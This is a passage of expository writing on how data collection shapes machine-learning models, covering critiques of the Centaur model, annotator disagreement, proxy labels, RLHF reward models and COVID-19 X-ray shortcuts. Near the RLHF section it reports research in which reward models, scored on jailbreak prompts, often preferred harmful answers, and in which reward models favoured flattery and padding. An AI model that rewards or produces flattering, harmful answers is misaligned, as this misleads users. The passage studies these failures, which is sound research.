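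Centaur again scored better than Llama on six further kinds of experiment, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of them, a long sequential decision task. These results are hard to explain if Centaur only memorised its training experiments. They are a weaker test of whether it learned the pipeline, because the same group wrote up the new experiments as text in the same way.

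The researchers chose experiments that they could put into text without losing much information, and they acknowledge that this selects against experiments that language cannot express. They also simplified some instructions and limited transcripts to about 32,768 tokens, or word pieces. In one task, people picked the odd one out from photographs of three objects, but the transcripts give only the objects' names. The published examples contain no response times, although the team had nearly four million and used them in a separate analysis. The transcripts also mostly lack the participants' ages, personality traits and social circumstances. The participants were mainly from Western, educated and rich populations.

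Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Even Wrong* that the researchers had not given people the text-only versions that Centaur reads. The original experiments could include images and timed presentation, so nobody knows whether people would make the same choices if they read only the text.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) partly tests how much leaving out personal details worsens predictions. It introduces Psych-201, a larger dataset with 208,021 participants and details such as age, nationality and education. Adding these details to the prompt changed how well language models predicted individual choices by only −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. But these were ready-made models that had not learned from such details alongside behaviour, so a model trained on both could still benefit.

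### Taking the prompt apart

The Nature paper contains evidence that Centaur relies heavily on participants' earlier choices. For two experiments, Binz and colleagues estimated a noise ceiling, the best score possible given the randomness in people's answers. Centaur exceeded it because the standard estimate ignores patterns across trials, which Centaur could use. When it had to predict each response without the earlier ones, Centaur only matched the specialised models, at roughly half of the estimated ceiling.

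Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated task information from choice history. They found that Centaur could outperform the specialised models even when the prompt left out the task, but did worse than those models on other tasks when the earlier choices were removed. They concluded that much of Centaur's advantage comes from the sequence of choices.

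In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur with three altered prompts on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. The tasks included choosing between options with related rewards and learning which trees grow well in which garden. The first prompt left out the instructions but kept the trial descriptions. The second replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J, regardless of the rest of the prompt. The third kept only the sequence of the participant's key presses.

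Without the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, and on two it beat Llama given the full prompt. The pattern was the same when Centaur was told to answer J. Given only the sequence of keys, it beat the specialised models on two tasks. Its predictions were significantly worse with every altered prompt than with the original, so it used the removed information. Liu and Ding nevertheless conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

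The misleading instruction is a weaker test than it appears. Models were still scored on predicting what the participant did under the original instructions, and the prompt still contained a record of a person who did not always press J. A model that predicts well would use that record and ignore the misleading instruction. The first choice in a session, before any such record exists, would be a cleaner test. Leaving out the instructions has a similar weakness, because the task is fairly easy to work out from a trial that describes a tree, a garden, the key pressed and the points won.

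The prompt with only the keys is more informative. It looks unlike anything in training, which should hurt Centaur, yet Centaur still beat the specialised models on two tasks. This may be partly because Binz and colleagues fitted those models with one set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur could adapt to each person as the session went on. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers normally fit such models to individuals.

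A much broader test points the other way. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained their own smaller models on Psych-101 and altered the prompts for 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over chance survived:

*R* = (ln *k* − NLL with the altered prompt) / (ln *k* − NLL with the original prompt)

Here *k* is the number of possible responses and NLL is the negative log-likelihood. A value of 1 means no loss, 0 means chance performance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

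| Prompt | Average *R* |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Only the allowed responses as instructions; stimuli and feedback replaced by phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
| Only the allowed responses and past choices | −0.26 |

The instructions accounted for 12.5% of the total loss, the content of the stimuli and feedback for 75.7%, and the remaining sentence pattern for 11.7%. So on average, past choices alone were not enough for these models. But Oh and Gobet found that they were enough in the two sequential tasks Xie and Zhu had examined, so the earlier result holds for those tasks but not for most of the dataset.

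The largest of these eight models had 14 billion parameters, compared with Centaur's 70 billion, so the result may not apply exactly to Centaur. A model that received no useful information but stayed suitably unsure would score zero, so the negative scores mean that the unfamiliar prompts made the models confidently wrong. The experiment therefore shows that the trained models depend on stimuli and feedback, but it doesn't measure how well a model trained only on past choices could do.

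The Centaur team has not published a direct answer to these tests. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the team had not responded to questions about Liu and Ding's results by publication. In the same article, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute argued that four tasks do not refute the research programme but shift the burden of proof. Before the tests appeared, Binz had agreed in The New York Times (2025) that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind.

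The closest evidence to a rebuttal comes from the Psych-201 study, in which Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted people better than its base model on tasks absent from its training, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). Oh and Gobet's results for smaller models are less favourable. All fourteen of their trained models beat the best untrained one on Psych-101, but only three did on eighteen new experiments. This comparison disadvantages the smallest trained models, since the best untrained model had 14 billion parameters.

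### Habits of people and habits of procedures

Even if Centaur relied mostly on past choices, it might not have learned the pipeline, because people do repeat themselves, alternate, and stay with an option that has just produced a reward. If a participant repeats the previous choice 80% of the time, a model that used only this tendency would have an average negative log-likelihood of 0.50 on a two-option task, compared with 0.69 for guessing (lower is better). If the same person would also repeat choices when looking at pictures instead of reading text, the tendency comes from the person rather than the pipeline.

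Other patterns in a sequence come from the experimenter's procedure. In one experiment in Psych-101, people chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and each answer determined the next offer so that the offers converged on the point where the person was indifferent between the two. When Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials, their models' predictions changed in this experiment but hardly at all in the odd-one-out task, where order carries no information. They interpret this as proper use of each task's structure, which is correct if the goal is to predict that experiment. But the dependence on order is also partly a trace of the pipeline, because a different procedure for measuring the same person's patience would have produced a different sequence of answers.

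A model that relies on a pattern in the data may be unable to behave like a person, whether the pattern comes from people or from the procedure. Namazova and colleagues tested this by feeding models their own choices instead of a participant's. In one task, which used choices from a simulated learner rather than people, the first of two options was rewarded 80% of the time and the second 20%, and the odds switched after 50 trials. A model that tends to repeat the last choice predicts choices reasonably well, since most trials are repeats, but it fails to switch when it plays alone. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama, but it switched less clearly when playing alone, and in some runs it never switched.

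Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have more choices ahead of them. Centaur did not reproduce that effect. Binz and colleagues had reported success on the same task, but they compared total reward and a fitted measure of exploration, whereas Namazova and colleagues looked at how often the model picked the better option as fewer trials remained. A model can match people on some of these measures but not others.

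Other critics dispute a different claim, that Centaur works like a mind. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, report wildly implausible behaviour under absurd instructions, and the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* adds that its short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's. The memory difference may be partly due to the format, because a transcript contains every earlier trial word for word, while the participant had to remember them. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that other language models came close to Centaur's fit on the two-step task when given only a description of how the task works. A close fit is therefore poor evidence of human-like mechanisms, and equally poor evidence of a shortcut learned from Psych-101,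 since those models weren't trained on it.

None of these tests shows that the omissions caused Centaur's reliance on past choices. The critics altered the prompts of a model already trained on the text, and Oh and Gobet trained new models on the same text. To isolate the effect of an omission, researchers would have to train the same base model twice on the same sessions, once with the photographs or response times and once without, then compare the two on experiments from elsewhere. Including the omitted data might reduce the reliance on past choices, or it might give the model another shortcut.

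### When an extra signal makes a model worse

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that more information can harm imitation learning, which trains a model to copy an expert's actions. In its example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model trained on video that includes the dashboard can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian the driver is braking for. When the model drives, the light comes on only after the car has braked, so the model may never start braking. A model trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on the view of the road instead.

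"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" added the previous action to the model's input in simulated control problems and Atari games. Imitators with the extra input performed worse than those without it, because an expert's next action usually resembles the last one and a model can predict it by copying. Psych-101 allows the same shortcut, since a model can read the participant's earlier keypresses. Deleting those keypresses would block the shortcut, but it would also remove evidence of real habits and, in learning tasks, much of what the participant had found out so far.

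The case for discarding irrelevant signals is clearer in photographs. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) separated objects from their backgrounds in ImageNet pictures. Models could often identify the class from the background alone, and with the most misleading backgrounds they misclassified up to 87.5% of images even though they could recognise the object. Training on objects with randomly swapped backgrounds made models depend less on the background. This method works when the unwanted signal has a clear boundary. It would not have worked on the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, because most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital.

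The data-processing inequality holds even when deleting a signal helps. In the old rooms, the hum carries 0.53 bits about depression, almost twice as much as intonation, so removing it lowers accuracy there. At the third clinic, the hum carries no information about depression, and a model trained without it does better there. The inequality applies to one set of recording conditions at a time, so a deletion that loses a lot of information in the training data can still help at a new clinic.

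Discarding a signal protects a model when the collection procedure ties that signal to the label, the team can remove it from every example in the same way, and enough human signal remains. It does harm when it removes human signals that would have outweighed a trace, as with the pauses, or when it affects one label more than the other. For instance, a filter for noisy recordings would mostly remove patients recorded at the humming clinics, and the patients who remain could be an unusual group.

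A team often won't know in advance which signals come from the collection pipeline. It can store a signal but leave it out of training until data from another clinic arrives, then compare models trained with and without it. This works for Anna's pauses, which take up little space in a recording she has already agreed to. Storing video of her face, however, puts her privacy at risk even if no model ever uses it.

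## Compressing people's judgements into labels

A team that keeps every second of Anna's interview still has to label it before training. Suppose the team drops the questionnaire and asks ten psychiatrists to listen to each clip and say whether the speaker is depressed, then stores the majority's answer. The stored label doesn't record how many psychiatrists disagreed. It may also depend on the screen they used, the clips they had just heard and the wording of the question.

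### What a majority vote removes

If six psychiatrists hear depression in a clip and four don't, the label is "depressed", just as it would be if all ten agreed. Entropy measures the difference between those two votes in bits:

*H* = −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.97

The 6–4 vote on the clip has an entropy of 0.97 bits, on a scale from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split. An eleventh psychiatrist's answer is therefore almost as hard to predict as a coin toss, but the label doesn't show this. The label also depends on which psychiatrists are asked. If 60% of all psychiatrists would call the clip depressed, the majority of a randomly chosen panel of three would disagree with them 35% of the time.

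The information lost in the label is also missing from training. If *q* is the model's probability of depression, a "depressed" label gives an error of −ln *q*, which pushes *q* towards 1. A soft label stores the share of annotators behind each answer, here 0.6 and 0.4. The error is then −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *q* = 0.6. Keeping the ten votes as ten separate training examples has the same effect. Majority and soft labels both favour "depressed" for this clip, so a team that only measures accuracy against majority labels may see no difference.

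Even a soft label doesn't show whether people disagree or are each unsure. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) points out that both can produce the same distribution. Six psychiatrists may be sure that Anna is depressed and four sure that she isn't, or all ten may be about 60% sure that she is. A longer recording might settle the second case but probably not the first.

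Much of the research on disagreement comes from natural language inference. In this task, an annotator decides whether, given one sentence (the premise), a second sentence (the hypothesis) must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could tick several labels, but 83% of responses contained only one. Most of the variation came from disagreement between annotators who each had a clear opinion.

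### Evidence that disagreement is informative

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term human label variation for plausible differences between annotators who are doing their best. They may differ because the item is ambiguous, they hold different views, or several answers are correct. Slips of attention count as errors. Plank cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who had 50 people annotate nearly 500 inference items and found plausible variation in at least 20% of them. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) describes those disagreements as reproducible, which would be surprising if a few careless annotators had caused them.

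Showing that a model benefits from soft labels is harder, because collecting more judgements also corrects wrong labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They recruited 480 people to look at images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and at ambiguous digits generated by a neural network. About six people saw each image and answered yes, no or unsure for every digit from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels or soft labels.

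On the MNIST digits that divided people, networks trained on soft labels that counted "unsure" as half a vote were 0.9 to 3.9 percentage points more accurate than networks trained on majority labels, measured against the original labels. The smallest of those gains is within the variation between training runs. Pavlovic and colleagues see more value in two other benefits. Training was more stable, and the networks were better calibrated, in that their probabilities came closer to the human split on difficult images. Another model had labelled the generated digits, and for about a third of them people's most common answer differed from that label. Digits are much simpler than voices or opinions, but their simplicity made it possible to isolate the effect.

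### How much of it is plain error

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes as noise, and uses "signal" only for differences that come from people's beliefs and experience. It is hard to tell from a 6–4 vote whether the disagreement is noise or signal.

In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 inference items and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same four judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. They upheld 88.6% of their own explanations and rejected or were unsure about the rest. Counting only the upheld labels raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

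Some of the disagreement was therefore error by the annotators' own standards, but much of it was not, since an average of 1.5 different labels per item remained, down from about 1.8. The researchers chose items already known to divide people, so the 11% is not a general error rate. The annotators also read their colleagues' explanations before judging their own, and a good argument may have persuaded some of them to reject defensible labels.

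Another approach is to ask the same person the same question again, once they have had time to forget their first answer. This helps to separate an annotator's steady tendencies (*ρ* in the formula of Chew and colleagues) from momentary noise (*σ*). Researchers rarely do it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported such a check. Consistency doesn't prove that a label is valid, though, because someone who misread the guidelines may misread them again.

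Annotators can disagree because a text is ambiguous or because they lack context, not only because they are careless or have different values. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), annotators judged how two pieces of text relate, for instance as cause and effect. The study attributes 31% of the disagreement to inherent ambiguity and names missing context as another source. Annotators who saw a fragment of a novel had to guess at the rest of the story. Showing them the previous page might have produced agreement, so the disagreement due to missing context reflects how the data was collected.

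### Predicting how people will split

Disagreement is not pure noise if systems can predict it from the text. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 15 teams tried to predict label distributions for sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference. On the irony data, the winning system did modestly better than a baseline that always gave the most common distribution. Its distributions were 0.42 away from the human ones on average, compared with 0.52 for the baseline. This distance adds up the gaps for both labels, so the system missed the share of people who saw irony by about 21 percentage points and the baseline by about 26.

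All three top systems first predicted each annotator's label and then added up the predictions. Predicting individual labels was harder. On the irony data, which had 506 annotators, the winner got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common label. No other system beat that baseline significantly.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked language models directly what proportion of annotators would choose a label. They compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which are trained on problems with checkable answers. On items where people were deeply divided, the reasoning models came closer to the human split in only 9 of 50 matched comparisons. Making them reason for longer rarely helped.

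Neither group did well on those items. The researchers had selected items where between a third and two-thirds of people chose each answer, so always guessing 50% would never be off by more than 17 percentage points. Averaged over model sizes, the language models were off by 19 to 29 points. On random samples, which give a fairer test, small models that Ni and colleagues had trained on thousands of human labels were better than the language models at identifying contested posts. For hate speech, predictions from the better of the two small models correlated with actual disagreement at 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the best language model result.

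These language models date from early 2025, but *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) sums up recent research as also showing partial alignment between the label distributions of models and people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), most of the models tested were less consistent across prompts when labelling texts that human coders had disagreed on. This inconsistency may therefore help a team find contested items, even if it doesn't match the proportion of people who would choose each label.

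A majority label can also make an AI judge look better than people. Suppose people split 60–40 on every item. Two randomly chosen people will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always picks the majority answer will match the majority label every time. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) describes this problem in evaluations of AI judges for computer code. When human raters disagreed on an item, pooled labels often made the AI judges appear to match or surpass them.

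### What the labelling screen adds

Kern and colleagues' hate-speech experiment, which compared five versions of a labelling screen, also shows how the screen affected labels for offensive language. The last two columns give the balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on positive and negative cases) of models trained on each version's labels. The test labels came from all five versions combined.

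| Version of the task | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% | 0.690 | 0.772 |
| Each tweet: hate speech, then offensive | 29.6% | 58.8% | 0.704 | 0.792 |
| Each tweet: offensive, then hate speech | 28.2% | 58.5% | 0.681 | 0.802 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 33.5% | 54.4% | 0.701 | 0.797 |
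| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% | 0.696 | 0.794 |

Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen, which needs the fewest clicks, is the most common design in practice. It produced the fewest positive labels of both kinds and the weakest models for offensive language. When annotators went through all their tweets twice, whichever question came second got fewer positive answers, perhaps because the annotators were tired. The models' accuracy varied by three points at most. Agreement between their predictions ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language (1 is perfect), but some disagreement would be expected between any two separately trained networks.

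When every annotator uses the same screen, the screen gives a model no shortcut within that dataset. It mostly shifts how readily the model calls something offensive. But merging datasets can create a shortcut. If annotators labelled football forums on one screen and political forums on another, the difference between the screens becomes tied to the topic, and a model trained on both datasets can learn it as though it were a difference between football fans and voters.

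Adding a step to the annotation procedure can change both the average rating and how much annotators disagree. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) tested a step meant to bring annotators' lived experience into the task. The 60 people who went through it gave higher harm ratings than the 44 who did not (3.12 compared with 2.78), and the entropy of their labels was also higher (2.05 bits compared with 1.88). We cannot tell from the experiment which set of ratings is closer to what people really think.

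The order of the items also affects their labels. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) found that labels in three datasets depended on the previous item. Depending on the task, a poor item could raise or lower the next one's rating. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator reported that after several very subjective texts in a row, they tended to score the next one as less subjective. The paper gives no statistics on this effect, but it cites work by Beck and colleagues (2024) that reports order effects for hate speech and offensive language.

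Giving each annotator a different random order turns most of this into noise that averages out over many annotators. With a fixed order, it doesn't average out. If all ten psychiatrists heard the clinic's recordings before the campus recordings, any drift in their standards would correlate with the recording site, and so with the hum.

### Writing a sentence to fit a label

In the cases so far, the text or recording existed before the label, but in some datasets the label comes first. To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), researchers showed workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This method makes it easy to collect equal numbers of each label, but every sentence also reflects its writer's strategy for producing that label.

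Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, showed how visible those strategies were. They trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses. No one can know whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, yet the classifier got 67% of SNLI's labels right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it got about 53% right.

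Words like "nobody" and "never" pointed to contradiction, since negating a caption is an easy way to make it false. "Sleeping" did too, because it contradicts almost any activity. Neutral sentences were longer because workers added a reason or a detail. Some of the workers' habits seem to come from the instructions, where the example of entailment turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors". Both "animals" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment in the data.

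Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into items the premise-blind classifier got right and items it got wrong. The best of three full inference models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The gap suggests that the models used the same clues as the classifier, although the second group may also be harder for other reasons. Deleting the easy items would not have solved the problem, because removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would make the word a sign of the other two labels.

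Language models now do much of the writing. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave the SNLI workers' instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses predicted the labels with 86% to 96% accuracy on the three machine-written datasets and 72% on the human one. More than 10,000 times, GPT-4 contradicted a caption by writing that someone was swimming in a pool. Many of the words that gave away the labels in the models' hypotheses appeared in the prompt, so the instructions influenced what the models wrote, as they had with the workers.

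The old data still contains the original clues. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a model given only the hypotheses was again most confident about contradictions, and the words most associated with contradictions were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

### Recognising the annotator

Each worker also has a personal style. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), Geva, Goldberg and Berant studied three language datasets in which a few workers had written most of the examples. Models did better when their input included an identifier for the worker, and they could recognise the most productive workers from the text alone. They often did worse on examples by workers absent from the training data, so Geva and colleagues recommended testing on examples from new workers. Similarly, having clips of the same speakers in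 both training and testing inflated the score in Yeh and colleagues' depression experiment.

Labels can also reflect which annotator assigned them. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) shows that the four annotators in the VariErr data differed in how often they used each label. Suppose one person calls 40% of tweets hateful and another 20%. If the first person labels all the tweets about football, a model trained on those labels will overestimate how hateful football tweets are. Assigning tweets at random removes this link between topic and annotator.

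Since 2019, many researchers have started to give models the annotator's identity on purpose. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, describes models that estimate

*p*(*y* | *h*, *e*)

where *h* is the representation of the item and *e* a representation of the annotator. Such a model can predict that one person will find a joke offensive and another won't. In the 2025 competition, examples of an annotator's earlier labels greatly improved the winning system, while age, gender and similar details made almost no difference to it. But every annotator in the test data had also been in the training data, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge. The competition therefore doesn't show how well these systems would work for a stranger.

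An annotator's identity helps predict what that person will say, but it is irrelevant to whether one sentence follows from another.

### When the label stands in for something else

A perfectly accurate label can still measure the wrong thing. Developers often use a proxy label, an easily recorded quantity that they expect to follow the one they care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, describes the best-known case, a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program was meant to find the sickest people, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

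Less money was spent on caring for Black patients than for equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, they had about 26% more chronic conditions. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

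For example, suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions. The first gets care worth $2,500 a year for each condition, while the second, who lives far from a clinic, gets care worth $2,000 for each. A perfect prediction of annual cost would be $10,000 for the first and $8,000 for the second, so a cut-off of $9,000 would admit only the first.

A larger dataset or a more accurate model would not have fixed this, because the costs were correct. Testing the model on data from a new source could also miss the problem, since the predictions would hold up at a second hospital with the same unequal access. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the scores with separate measures of illness. If the depression app used antidepressant prescriptions, a tempting proxy, it would label every depressed person who had never seen a doctor as healthy.

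### Choosing between two answers

Developers of chatbots rely on a very compressed kind of label. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score *u*, to predict these choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*))

Further training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The label records which answer the rater preferred, but not how much they cared.

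Suppose that raters compare a short answer with a detailed one, and each rater always picks a favourite.

| Group | Share of raters | Preference for the detailed answer | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers short | 60% | −1 | −0.6 |
| Prefers detailed | 40% | +3 | +1.2 |
| All raters | 100% | | +0.6 |

The detailed answer is better by 0.6 units on average, but the short one wins 60% of the comparisons. The reward model therefore scores the short answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and the chatbot learns to give short answers to everyone.

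A better way of fitting the model would not help. If the second group preferred detail by only 0.3 units, the average would favour the short answer by 0.48, but the choices would be exactly the same. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove more generally that when something that influences the raters is missing from the data, no method can always recover the average preference from comparisons alone. They call the missing influence hidden context, which may be who the raters are, the instructions they were given, or even the day of the week.

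The result changes if each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula, under which someone with a weak preference often picks the answer they like less. The first group then chooses the short answer 73% of the time and the second group 5% of the time, so the short answer gets only 46% of the votes. The detailed answer wins because the first group's inconsistent choices reflect how weak their preference is. Real raters probably lie somewhere between these two cases.

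Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data and all pairs compared equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability of being preferred to the alternatives. With more than two answers, this ranking can differ from the majority's preference. If we add a rambling answer to the example, the first group ranks the answers short, detailed, rambling, and the second ranks them detailed, rambling, short.

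| Answer | Beats short | Beats detailed | Beats rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The detailed answer now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind and 60% still prefer the short one. The ranking of two answers thus depends on which other answers the developer included, so it partly reflects the pipeline. This dependence also gives raters a reason to lie. If the first group claimed to prefer the rambling answer to the detailed one, the detailed answer's average would fall to 40% and the short one would win.

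It isn't obvious that the average should decide. Comparing the strength of different people's preferences is difficult, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Their example, however, supports taking strength into account. A chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families who would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Training on these users' choices removes information that a minority badly needs.

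They also tested the effect of hidden context on real data. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some raters were asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but a reward model trained on all their choices has no information about which instruction applied. The researchers had reward models score pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot produce something it should refuse. A model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness choices and 25.1% for one trained on both.

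As a remedy, they had the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. The ranges were wider when the two kinds of choices were mixed, so a wide range can alert a developer to missing context. In one version, judging answers by the low end of their range cut the harmful preferences from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness.

### What reward models pick up

Reward models also learn what a good answer tends to look like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested preference models on pairs of answers written to differ mainly in one feature, such as length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The models chose the answer with more of the feature in over 60% of cases and disagreed with people's choices in about 40%, so they had exaggerated any preference for these features in their training data. An earlier paper, *From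 Lists to Emojis* (2024), found that both reward models and human evaluators favoured lists, bold text, links and emojis. It also showed that skewing less than 1% of the training data towards a format was enough to bias a reward model.

Such cues are highly available in Hermann and colleagues' sense. A network can detect an answer's length far more easily than whether its third paragraph is true. If raters choose the longer answer slightly more often, for whatever reason, length becomes an easy way to predict their choices. The small preference for overused words that Juzek and Ward measured could grow in the same way.

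Disagreement over chatbot answers is much harder to predict than disagreement over hate speech. Ni and colleagues also tested models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of several annotators' preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. The small models that had done well on hate speech failed there, with correlations between predicted and actual disagreement of 0.00 and 0.02. The best language model reached 0.23. Much of the disagreement in HelpSteer2 may be noise, as Ghafouri and colleagues' work on unstable preferences would suggest, or it may depend on facts about the raters that the text of an answer doesn't contain.

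A preference for long answers may come from the task. A rater who compares two answers for a minute may reward the longer one for looking thorough. Someone who has to use the answer to cook a meal or fix a computer might choose differently. A developer could test this by asking the same raters to use both answers before choosing. If the preference for length disappeared, it came from the quick comparison, and a chatbot trained on it would write longer answers without helping anyone.

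## Keeping collection cheap

Developers pay for raters' time, so they may ask a rater to compare two recipes on a screen, which takes a minute, rather than cook both, which would take an evening. Cost also explains many other choices in a collection pipeline. Setting up a place to collect data is usually expensive, while each further record from it is cheap, so teams tend to collect similar cases together, from one source, in one session or through one channel. Cases from the same source may then share the same answer, and a model can score well by recognising the source.

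Suppose the team building the depression app pays $5,000 to arrange for one group of people to record in one place, plus $50 per recording. If the patients record in a clinic and the controls in the campus booth, 200 recordings cost $20,000. Splitting both groups evenly between the two places takes four arrangements instead of two and raises the total to $30,000. The hum would then be unrelated to depression. But the extra $10,000 buys no extra recordings, and the score on the team's own test would fall because the model could no longer use the hum.

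### COVID-19 X-rays from separate archives

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers who wanted to detect the disease in chest X-rays had few images of infected patients, but they could download large archives of older X-rays. Several teams took positive images from one collection and negative images from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) investigated what networks learn from such data.

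They built two datasets. In the first, the negatives were 112,120 X-rays from the NIH, and the positives came from GitHub-COVID, a collection of 408 X-rays that its creators had gathered from figures in scientific papers and other online sources. The second was meant to be a fairer case, because both of its parts came from the region of Valencia in Spain. It combined 96,270 older X-rays from one hospital with 1,596 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from several hospitals. The October 2020 preprint by DeGrave and colleagues gives these AUC scores (0.5 is chance):

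| Training data | New images from the same sources | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and GitHub-COVID | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The networks lost roughly half of their advantage over chance when tested on the other dataset. Using a single region did not help, perhaps because the two Valencian collections still differed in many ways. For example, 58% of the positive X-rays there were taken from front to back, compared with 5% of the negatives. In the first dataset, this view was less common among the positives, with 26% of the GitHub-COVID images taken from front to back, compared with 40% of the NIH images. A network that had learned from the Valencian data to associate this view with COVID-19 would therefore have been misled on the first dataset.

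X-rays usually carry a small marker showing the patient's left or right side, and the markers looked different in the two sources. DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image. The network's log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which is a change in probability from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive image's log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of nearly 99%. Both changes were much larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. This is strong evidence that the network used the marker in those two images, but it doesn't show how much the marker mattered across the dataset.

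The drop in scores remained when the researchers counted Valencian images as positive only if a radiologist had noted visible signs of disease. Labeling differences could otherwise have explained the drop, because a positive label in Valencia meant a positive laboratory test, whereas an X-ray in a scientific paper probably shows visible signs. Simpler models did no better either.

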